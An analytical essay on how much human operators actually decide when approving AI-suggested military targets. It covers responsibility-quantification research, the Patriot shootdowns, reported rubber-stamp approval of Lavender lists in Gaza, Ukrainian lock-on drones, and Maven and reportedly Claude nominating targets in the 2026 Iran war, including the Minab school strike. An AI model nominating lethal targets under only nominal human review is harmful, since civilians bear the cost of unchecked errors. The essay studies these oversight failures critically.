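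## How much of the decision the confirming human makes

An operator who must press a button before a weapon fires has formal authority over the shot, but their influence depends on how often their judgment changes what the weapon hits. Suppose two gunners each receive 100 cues. The first approves all 100 after a glance, while the second examines each object and rejects 15. Both comply with a rule that a person must approve every shot, but only the second changed the outcome.

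People who have no authority to fire can also influence the decision. For example, the engineer who sets the software's threshold affects every cue the gunners see.

### A measure of the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish an operator's role responsibility, meaning the duties the operator has to answer for, from causal responsibility, meaning the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. They measure the contribution by how hard it would be to predict the operator's action from the software's output alone. For an operator who either fires or holds fire:

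responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's action and Y is the software's output, here a mark or no mark. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. A choice equally likely to go either way has 1 bit of entropy, one that goes the same way 80 percent of the time has 0.72 bits, and a certain one has none. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about the operator's action for someone who knows the software's output.

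The table applies the formula to four imaginary operators. Each deals with 100 objects, of which the software has marked 50.

| Operator | Fires at marked objects | Fires at unmarked objects | H(X) | Uncertainty left, given the mark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Has separate evidence on every object | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 72% |
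| Has separate evidence on marked objects only | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 37% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The operator who always follows the software scores zero because the mark predicts every shot. An operator with separate evidence, such as a drone's view from above, sometimes disagrees with the software. After a mark, this operator fires 80 percent of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and the same amount remains when there is no mark. The score is therefore 72 percent, but it does not measure the share of decisions the operator changed, since the operator departed from the software's advice on only 20 of the 100 objects.

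A gunner who relies on cues to search is closer to the operator who has evidence only about marked objects than to the one who has evidence about every object. Both operators reject the same number of cues, but the first scores about half as much as the second because the software alone determines what happens to the 50 unmarked objects.

The measure cannot distinguish good judgment from random behavior, as the coin tosser shows. A score of zero is also ambiguous. If every cue were right, an operator who checked each one carefully would approve them all and score zero, the same as one who approved them without looking. Their scores would differ only once the software made mistakes.

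To predict scores for a weapon, Douer and Meyer assume an ideal operator who knows how good the software is and weighs its advice correctly. In their example, one object in five is a target. The operator's share of the decision depends mainly on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from objects that resemble them. If the software is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20 percent, and at three times it is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is between 40 and 60 percent when both are accurate and between 60 and 80 percent when both are poor, because an operator has little reason to defer to poor software. Better recognition software can therefore reduce the operator's influence even if the button and the rule about who presses it stay the same.

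The operator's share of the decision can rise again if the designers and the operator disagree about which mistake is worse. When the software was three times as sensitive as the operator, that share was under 10 percent if the designers and the operator agreed. It rose to between 40 and 50 percent when one of them demanded more than ten times as much evidence as the other before calling an object a target.

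Douer and Meyer also find that an operator who must approve each shot can have the same score as one who can only veto it, since both choose between firing and holding based on the same information. But their calculation does not include time, so it leaves out cases where the operator is distracted or too slow, which is when the two designs differ.

Like Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, the model assumes that the person and the software have independent information. If a gunner has only the thermal image that the software uses, the gunner's ideal share of the decision would probably be lower than the model predicts.

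### What people contributed and what they felt

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared these predictions with what people did in two experiments. Sixty students played factory inspectors who had to decide from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed a classification system's classification of the item. The lengths of good and bad items overlapped more for half the students, who could judge about 69 percent of items correctly on their own, than for the other half, who could judge about 87 percent. Every student judged 100 items with a system that was about 69 percent accurate and 100 with one that was about 87 percent accurate, and the analysis used the last 50 of each.

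In the second experiment, thirty more students, all at the 69 percent level, used the stronger system at its normal threshold and at a much lower one. The lower threshold made the system mark many more items as defective.

The table gives the share an ideal student would have had, the share calculated from the students' actual choices, and the students' own ratings of their contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

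| Student | System | Ideal share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weaker, second experiment | Stronger | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weaker, second experiment | Stronger, low threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 with the ideal ones and 0.94 with felt contribution. Both correlations come from only six averages, and the measured shares could still be far from the ideal. Weaker students with the stronger system, for example, had a share of 43 to 46 percent when the ideal was 12.

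That extra influence made their decisions worse. Together with the system, these students performed about as well as someone who is right 84 percent of the time, while the system alone was right 87 percent of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability, which fits the earlier finding that people give a good aid too little weight. A designer who tried only to raise the operator's share of the decision could end up with a weapon that hits more of the wrong objects.

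The students could tell fairly accurately when they were contributing little. But further analysis suggests that their ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much they had changed the result. If gunners judge their own contribution the same way, those with unimpressive software may feel in charge even while they follow its suggestions.

The researchers also asked whether a person aided by the system remained responsible for the classification. With the stronger system at its normal threshold, the average answers ranged from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 7, while the students' ratings of their own contribution ranged from 2.3 to 3.9. The questions differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the students may have thought that someone can remain responsible for a task even if they contribute little to it.

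Each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, and the students learned after every answer whether they were right. Gunners often have neither advantage, so the percentages may not apply to them. The broader result, that a person's influence depends on how much information they have compared with the machine, is more likely to hold.

### Decisions made before a cue appears

The score describes how an operator responds to the software's output, but other people have already shaped that output. The table lists their main decisions. Responsibilities differ between programs, so the middle column shows who is usually responsible for each decision.

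| Decision | Who usually makes it | What it means for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Target library | The military chooses the target types, and the developer builds the library | A vehicle outside the library may get no cue, or the name of something it resembles |
| Training data | The developer and the analysts who label the images | Cues are less reliable in terrain or seasons that the images don't cover |
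| Threshold | The developer, sometimes with an adjustment for the commander or crew | More or fewer targets appear, along with more or fewer false cues |
| Search area | The commander or mission planner | Objects outside the area never appear |
| Ranking | The developer, following the commander's priorities | Objects low on the list may get little attention or none |
| Time allowed | Designers and commanders, within limits that the enemy's speed imposes | The operator can examine each object closely or only glance at it |
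| Rules of engagement | Senior commanders and their government | The operator may fire only at certain objects and in certain circumstances |

The second experiment shows how much one of these decisions can matter. Both versions of the system were equally able to tell defective items from good ones and differed only in their threshold. At their error rates, the two versions would produce the following results on 100 objects, 40 of which are targets.

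| | Normal threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Targets marked | 35 | 40 |
| Non-targets marked | 8 | 39 |
| Cue precision | 82% | 51% |
| Time per cue, if the operator has 10 minutes | 14 seconds | 8 seconds |

At the normal threshold, an operator who can fire only at marked objects cannot approve five of the 40 targets. At the low threshold, the operator can approve all 40 but has little more than half as long to look at each marked object. An operator who accepted every cue would hit 8 non-targets at the normal threshold and 39 at the low one. The person who lowered the threshold would have caused that difference, although the operator would still have approved every shot.

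Lowering the threshold also raised the students' measured share of the decision from 43 to 85 percent, because they had to overrule or ignore the system more often. A high share can therefore be a sign of bad cues.

Commanders may eventually be able to adjust some of these settings in the field. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose a dial that would let a commander set how much risk to accept. They prefer this to letting commanders move the threshold itself, because few would know how a confidence score relates to the risk of a mistake. For each detection, a controller would use the dial setting and the software's confidence to choose how many steps people must check.

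At the most cautious setting, people would verify the output of every step. At the least cautious, software would find the target, choose a weapon for it and check for danger to friendly troops and civilians before an officer saw the finished proposal. The officer would always make the final decision. Lowrance and colleagues describe this last check as a failsafe that makes it more acceptable to skip the earlier ones.

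The officer, however, would be reviewing information prepared largely by the same software, and could draw on other people's judgment only if they had checked the earlier steps. Without those checks, the officer would need more independent evidence to catch an error, but gathering it would take time, which that setting is meant to save. A commander who changed the setting would therefore change how reliably the officer could catch errors, even though the officer's authority stayed the same.

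### Judging a single shot

The responsibility score is an average over many decisions, so an inquiry can't use it to judge a single shot. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for that purpose. One measures the operator's share of the information by comparing how likely the object was to be a target given the software's evidence, the operator's own evidence, and both together. The share is zero if the operator's evidence adds nothing to the software's, and 100 percent if the software's evidence adds nothing to the operator's.

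The other measure, which covers the action, compares the expected value of what the operator did with that of the best available choice, given everything the operator knew at the time. A gunner with a badly blurred image and a cue from usually reliable software might contribute almost none of the information behind the decision and still make the most reasonable choice. An inquiry that looked only at who pressed the button would miss both facts.

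The best-documented case of crews who held authority but deferred to the machine is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defense units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot system classified a Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad, the aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the crew lacked equipment that would have shown them more of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Had they waited, it would probably have reclassified the aircraft. US investigators found that the crew had followed procedures and had not been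 negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), drawing on the official summary, reports that in the other case two batteries and a command center all mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a missile, and that their reports increased one another's confidence before the center ordered the launch. That inquiry also found breaches of launch procedure, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, so deference to the machine may explain less of that shootdown. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, found the Patriot's operating protocol largely automatic and poorly suited to a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged, and recommended giving operators more control.

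### Whether the last operator should carry the decision

Some researchers and critics hold that the operator confirms a target in name only unless he or she has independent information. Douer and Meyer cite Horowitz and Scharre's example of an operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorize a weapon whenever a light comes on. The operator has no reason to refuse any particular shot, and refusing some at random would spare targets and non-targets alike. On this view, the approval step adds little except a delay and a person to blame. Douer and Meyer call people who take the blame when a system fails "moral crumple zones", after the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash.

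This argument is convincing for the operator in the isolated room, but most gunners know something the software doesn't. They may have heard on the radio that a friendly platoon is nearby, or they may see a crew climbing out to surrender. The measure can also understate how much such knowledge matters, because it depends on how often an operator disagrees with the software, not on the consequences. If the software marked half of all objects, a gunner who fired only at marked objects and rejected one in a thousand of them would score less than 1 percent, even if the rejected object was an ambulance.

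Others argue that authority rightly rests with commanders and designers, so the last operator need not carry it alone. In *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux argues that people control even an autonomous weapon by designing it, giving it a mission, and choosing when and where to use it. He would require trained and certified staff to plan its use under set restrictions, and hold commanders accountable for unintended attacks. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group ARI applies similar reasoning to designers. It wants the military and Congress to be able to review designers' choices before a contract is awarded.

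The research organization CNA (2018) supports this view with evidence from combat. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan, even though people were making the decisions. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. From 2009, the NATO-led force moved more of the work to the planning stage, for example by learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area before an operation. Based on the available data, this appears to have reduced civilian casualties without hindering the missions.

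These figures show that a person at the trigger doesn't always prevent errors. They don't show that the person is useless, because they leave out attacks that soldiers called off after recognizing a civilian. Soldiers still made the final decision after 2009, so the improvement is evidence for adding earlier safeguards, not for removing that decision from soldiers. Deveraux and CNA mainly discuss autonomous weapons, whereas an army using aided recognition can have both careful planning and a well-informed operator.

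The two camps agree that requiring someone to press a button isn't enough. They disagree about whether giving the operator little influence is a design fault or an acceptable division of labor. The Tornado case gives some support to each. The crew had little information of their own, as the first camp would expect. But the British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Most were outside the crew's control, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the planning of aircraft routes.

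Spreading responsibility across so many people may also make it hard to hold anyone to account. Nobody was disciplined for either shootdown, though punishing the crews might well have been unfair. Deveraux proposes requiring formal investigations and a database of accidents like the one the military keeps for aviation safety. These would help designers and commanders correct their mistakes, but they would not by themselves establish who should be held responsible for a death.

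An experiment could test part of the disagreement. Researchers could give trained crews a realistic set of cues, some of them wrong, and compare firing at every cue, approval based on the software's own image, and approval with a separate source such as a drone's view. If approval based on the software's image prevented hardly any wrong shots, that approval would be nominal in that system. If the separate source prevented many wrong shots without losing many real targets, the remedy would be to give operators better information. The researchers could then repeat the test with a different threshold, a better target library or stricter rules of engagement. If those changes prevented more wrong shots than anything done at the operator's station, that would be a good reason to focus scrutiny on designers and commanders.

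Evidence from actual operations would be harder to interpret. CNA proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit people or objects by mistake. But it also suggests using autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to identify, so a lower error rate might reflect the setting rather than the weapon. A fair comparison would need similar missions and records of what the software marked, what the operator saw and for how long, and what the object turned out to be.

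Even complete records would not settle who should be held responsible for a mistake. If they showed that a commander's choice of search area caused most of the wrong shots in an operation, that would be a strong reason to hold the commander responsible for those shots. But a gunner who saw a crew surrendering and fired anyway would still be responsible for that shot.

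## Human approval of machine-suggested targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

A gunner can check a cue by looking at the marked object. In Gaza and Iran, where software drew on many kinds of data to help nominate people or buildings for attack, an officer approving a target list might see little more than a file. Drone pilots in Ukraine see the target they select, but jamming may disconnect them from the drone before it arrives.

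### From cue to nomination

The US system used in Iran began as aided recognition. When the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, analysts often spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven's software pointed out objects of interest as they appeared, and an analyst could check each cue on the same video. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests. The data company Palantir then became the main industry partner, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

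The current version, the Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data in one display. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use it to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It also suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon.

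A cue in a gunsight identifies a warm shape as a tank. A nomination may identify a man as a member of an armed group, or a building as part of a naval base. Live video can show that some nominations are wrong, for instance if children are playing in the yard, but it can seldom confirm them. It can show a man getting into a car, but not whose orders he follows. The officer therefore has to judge the records behind the nomination, including how old they are and whether the phone number in them still belongs to the same man.

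The file may also give a false impression of agreement. Suppose an old database wrongly lists a building as a barracks. The software nominates the building based on that entry, and the officer opens the file and finds the word "barracks". The officer seems to have confirmed the software's finding, but both relied on the same entry. To catch the error, the officer needs evidence the software did not use, such as a recent photograph.

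Lawyers call this kind of software a decision-support system. A post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes it from autonomous weapons because it proposes targets to people and can't attack those targets itself. SIPRI (2025) finds that both kinds of system affect the role of humans in targeting decisions. Directive 3000.09 arguably doesn't cover such software.

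### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Israel's systems comes from two sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call. In late 2023 they described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which nominates buildings and other structures. According to The Conversation, their report said it produced targets "almost automatically". In April 2024 they described Lavender, which marks people. Fortune (2024) reports that they shared the Lavender account with the Guardian.

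The reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets, according to Common Dreams. Lavender reportedly identified 37,000 people as potential targets, a figure Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* takes from the Guardian.

According to a passage in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping permission early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without having to find out why the software had marked someone or examine the intelligence it had used. One officer said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and described normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that the person was male. The army reportedly knew that about 10 percent of the markings were errors and that some of the people marked had only a loose connection to militant groups.

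In this passage, the 20 seconds is one officer's description of his or her own practice, though later coverage often treats it as the army's standard. Without records of the approvals, outsiders can't tell how many others worked the same way.

The reported check would also have caught few mistakes. A list of 1,000 people with a 10 percent error rate would include 100 who should not be there. If all 100 were men, checking for sex would remove none of them. If half were women, it would remove 50 and raise the list's accuracy from 90 percent to about 95 percent. Either way, the check would not help a man whom the software had confused with someone else.

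The error rate measures only whether the person was a militant, and it depends on how the army defined one. It does not count anyone else a bomb might kill. The Conversation describes a third system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to his family. Even if the identification was correct, someone still had to judge whether the strike was proportionate, and 20 seconds spent checking the man's sex would not help with that. Another officer may have made that judgment separately.

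The number of names alone probably did not force such short reviews. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the list would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 eight-hour days for 50 officers. That is slow for an army at war but possible, and the army would not have needed to review every name before attacking anyone.

The Israeli military disputes the account of the human role. It confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover reports that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

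Both accounts could be true, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision, even if the approval is a rubber stamp. By the responsibility measure described earlier, someone who approved every man on the list would contribute almost nothing. To answer the criticism, the military would have to show how often officers rejected a nomination, and on what evidence.

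### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack

A pilot who flies an attack drone by video depends on a radio link that carries pictures to the pilot and commands to the drone. Jamming can break the link, as can a hill or a row of trees when the drone descends, so the pilot is most likely to lose control just before impact. Ukraine now makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000, according to Stanley. Some carry a small computer for terminal guidance, which lets them finish the flight without the pilot.

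The pilot finds a target on the video, places a marker over it and tells the drone to lock on. The software stores what the object looks like, searches for the same pattern in each new frame and steers to keep it in the center of the picture. All this happens on the drone, so jamming the radio doesn't stop it. This is an example of the approve-once design described earlier.

The software has a much easier task than a missile that must find its own target, because it follows a patch of the image without having to identify what the patch shows. That keeps the computer cheap, but it also means that the software tracks a farm truck as well as it tracks a tank. A high hit rate would show that the drones usually reached whatever the pilots had marked, but not whether the pilots had marked the right targets.

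If the link holds after lock-on, the pilot may still be able to break off the attack, depending on the design. Once jamming cuts the link, the pilot can no longer switch targets, turn away if a civilian appears, or respond if the crew surrenders. The pilot also cannot correct the software if it starts to follow the wrong vehicle, which might happen when two similar trucks pass each other.

The farther away the pilot locks on, the more can change before the drone arrives. At 100 kilometers per hour, a drone covers 500 meters in 18 seconds and 2 kilometers in 72. Locking on from farther away gives better protection against jamming, but the pilot has to choose the target from a poorer image. If each pixel of the camera covers one meter at a distance of one kilometer, then by Johnson's rule of thumb the pilot could just detect a tank at about 1,100 meters but could not recognize it as a tank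 until about 290 meters. A pilot who locked on at 1,000 meters would be unable to tell from the image whether the target was a tank.

A second drone with a better camera often watches from above, and its operator may have identified the vehicle minutes earlier. That identification gives the pilot evidence independent of the attacking drone, if the pilot and the operator mean the same vehicle.

Some developers want software to find the target as well, so that the pilot would get a cue before choosing. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that one Ukrainian developer thought an American strike on a school during the war in Iran had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

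### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on February 28, 2026. The American operation, Epic Fury, used Maven from the start. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. On April 8, the White House said that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

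A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer, because many teams can work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war. If one person spent half an hour on each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people, and Maven has more than 50,000 users.

Official statements about speed don't settle the question either. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a related data system had cut "targeting timelines from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He evidently meant different parts of the process, but he did not say which part takes seconds or how long a person spends on one target.

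Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check that targets were legitimate. He also argued that because software combines so much of the intelligence, a single design flaw can have large effects. Feldstein didn't say how long the window was, so his remark is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement.

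The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is also unclear. Defense One (2026) describes it as one part of the Maven system. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets and works with Maven to identify points of interest. These accounts may differ partly in wording. The ATLAS engineers had also preferred "objects of interest" to "targets", and in both cases what people did with the entry afterward matters more than what it was called.

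### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Early reports gave totals as high as 175. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls above, though many early reports called it a girls' school. A local prosecutor counted 73 boys among the 120 pupils killed.

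The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. A record that still treated the building as part of the base was therefore about ten years out of date, and the school also had its own website.

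The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, when O'Connor's article appeared. The public's information comes from outside investigators and from officials who described the internal inquiry to reporters.

The evidence that the United States struck the school is strong. A preliminary American inquiry concluded that US forces were probably responsible, according to Just Security. A UN fact-finding mission found that two cruise missiles from a US strike had hit the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. As of June, the US had not officially admitted harming civilians there, according to Airwars.

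The preliminary finding also points to outdated intelligence. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the finding, who said that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post's sources, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also thought an intelligence error was the probable cause. This is the best supported of the possible explanations.

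Several reports say that people missed or ignored signs of the error, though the Pentagon has not confirmed these reports. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, writes that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the people preparing the strike missed the note, and the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned users to verify old intelligence again and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

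If CNN's sources are right, in this part of the failure the software gave a correct alert and people did not act on it, which is the opposite of automation bias. They may have seen so many alerts about old records that they stopped treating the alerts as important, as operators do with a gunsight that often marks rocks. The reports don't give the number of alerts.

No published inquiry has established that AI selected the school struck in Iran. Investigators examined the possibility, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site went onto an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, yet he calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on sources who blame people. In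 October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision.

These findings are compatible with Maven having listed the site. A record saying "naval base" could well have led the software to rank it highly, but the original error would still have been in the record. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether AI mistook a school for a target is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures.

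The argument is arithmetically plausible. If one record in a thousand were as misleading as the one for Minab, a campaign against 500 targets would probably include at most one such error, while a campaign against 13,000 would include about 13. Software that lets a military attack more places also leads it to act on more bad records, unless checking improves at the same rate.

More time with the same file might not have saved the school. Semafor notes that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. They would have needed to compare old satellite images with new ones. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser who had called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that the first images and intelligence a targeter receives are "just the start". He called the attack a failure of basic targeting standards. Amnesty International USA points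 out that journalists and human rights groups promptly confirmed after the strike that the building was a school.

### What witnesses told Congress

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that the software may produce results faster than people can verify them.

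The administration had stated its position months before. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted by Newswav. President Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. Neither statement refutes the witnesses' point, which holds if a person approves every target but can't check most of them.

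Records could show who is closer to the truth, but the military may not have them. When reporters asked earlier about AI's role in 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly killed civilians, the Pentagon replied that it was not possible to determine whether anyone had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press. If that is still true, an investigator could not compare errors in machine-nominated targets with errors in targets chosen by analysts.

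Larry Lewis, who founded CNA's center for autonomy and AI, told O'Connor the main risk is that nobody checks the results afterward. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that no one challenged, and software that copies existing procedures can repeat those mistakes faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm.

### Time, evidence and the power to stop

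The table compares what the person approving targets had in each war. The Gaza entry is based on the account of +972's sources, which the Israeli military disputes.

| | Time per decision | Independent evidence | Power to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, Lavender | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Little, since officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence | The officer could refuse a name before authorizing the strike |
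| Ukraine, terminal guidance | As long as the link and the battery allow | Live video, often with a view from a second drone | Full until lock-on, then none if jamming cuts the link |
| Iran, Maven | Not public | Potentially a great deal, but at Minab reviewers apparently relied on old data | Several people could object before launch |

Of the three, a Ukrainian pilot has the best evidence but may lose all control for the last 20 seconds. In the Iran case, the staff officers presumably had hours or days in which someone could have removed the school from the list, but no one with that power seems to have looked at a recent picture of it. In Gaza, an officer who worked the way +972's source described could refuse any name but had almost no information on which to base a refusal.

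The power to stop an attack is therefore of little use to someone who never learns of a reason to stop it. A rule fixing a minimum time per target would also have different effects in each war. In Gaza, a longer review would help only if officers also had to open the underlying intelligence. For a drone pilot, extra seconds before lock-on could help because the image sharpens as the drone approaches, but they also give the enemy more time to jam the drone.

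For fixed sites such as the one in Minab, the software could send a target for approval only after someone had compared a recent image with the old record. At ten minutes each, checking 13,000 targets would take about 2,200 hours, or seven people working eight-hour shifts for the 38 days. Obtaining the new images would take more time, and staff in a hurry might click through the comparison, as they reportedly did with the warnings. A second person who had not seen the original label could guard against this by describing what the building appeared to be.
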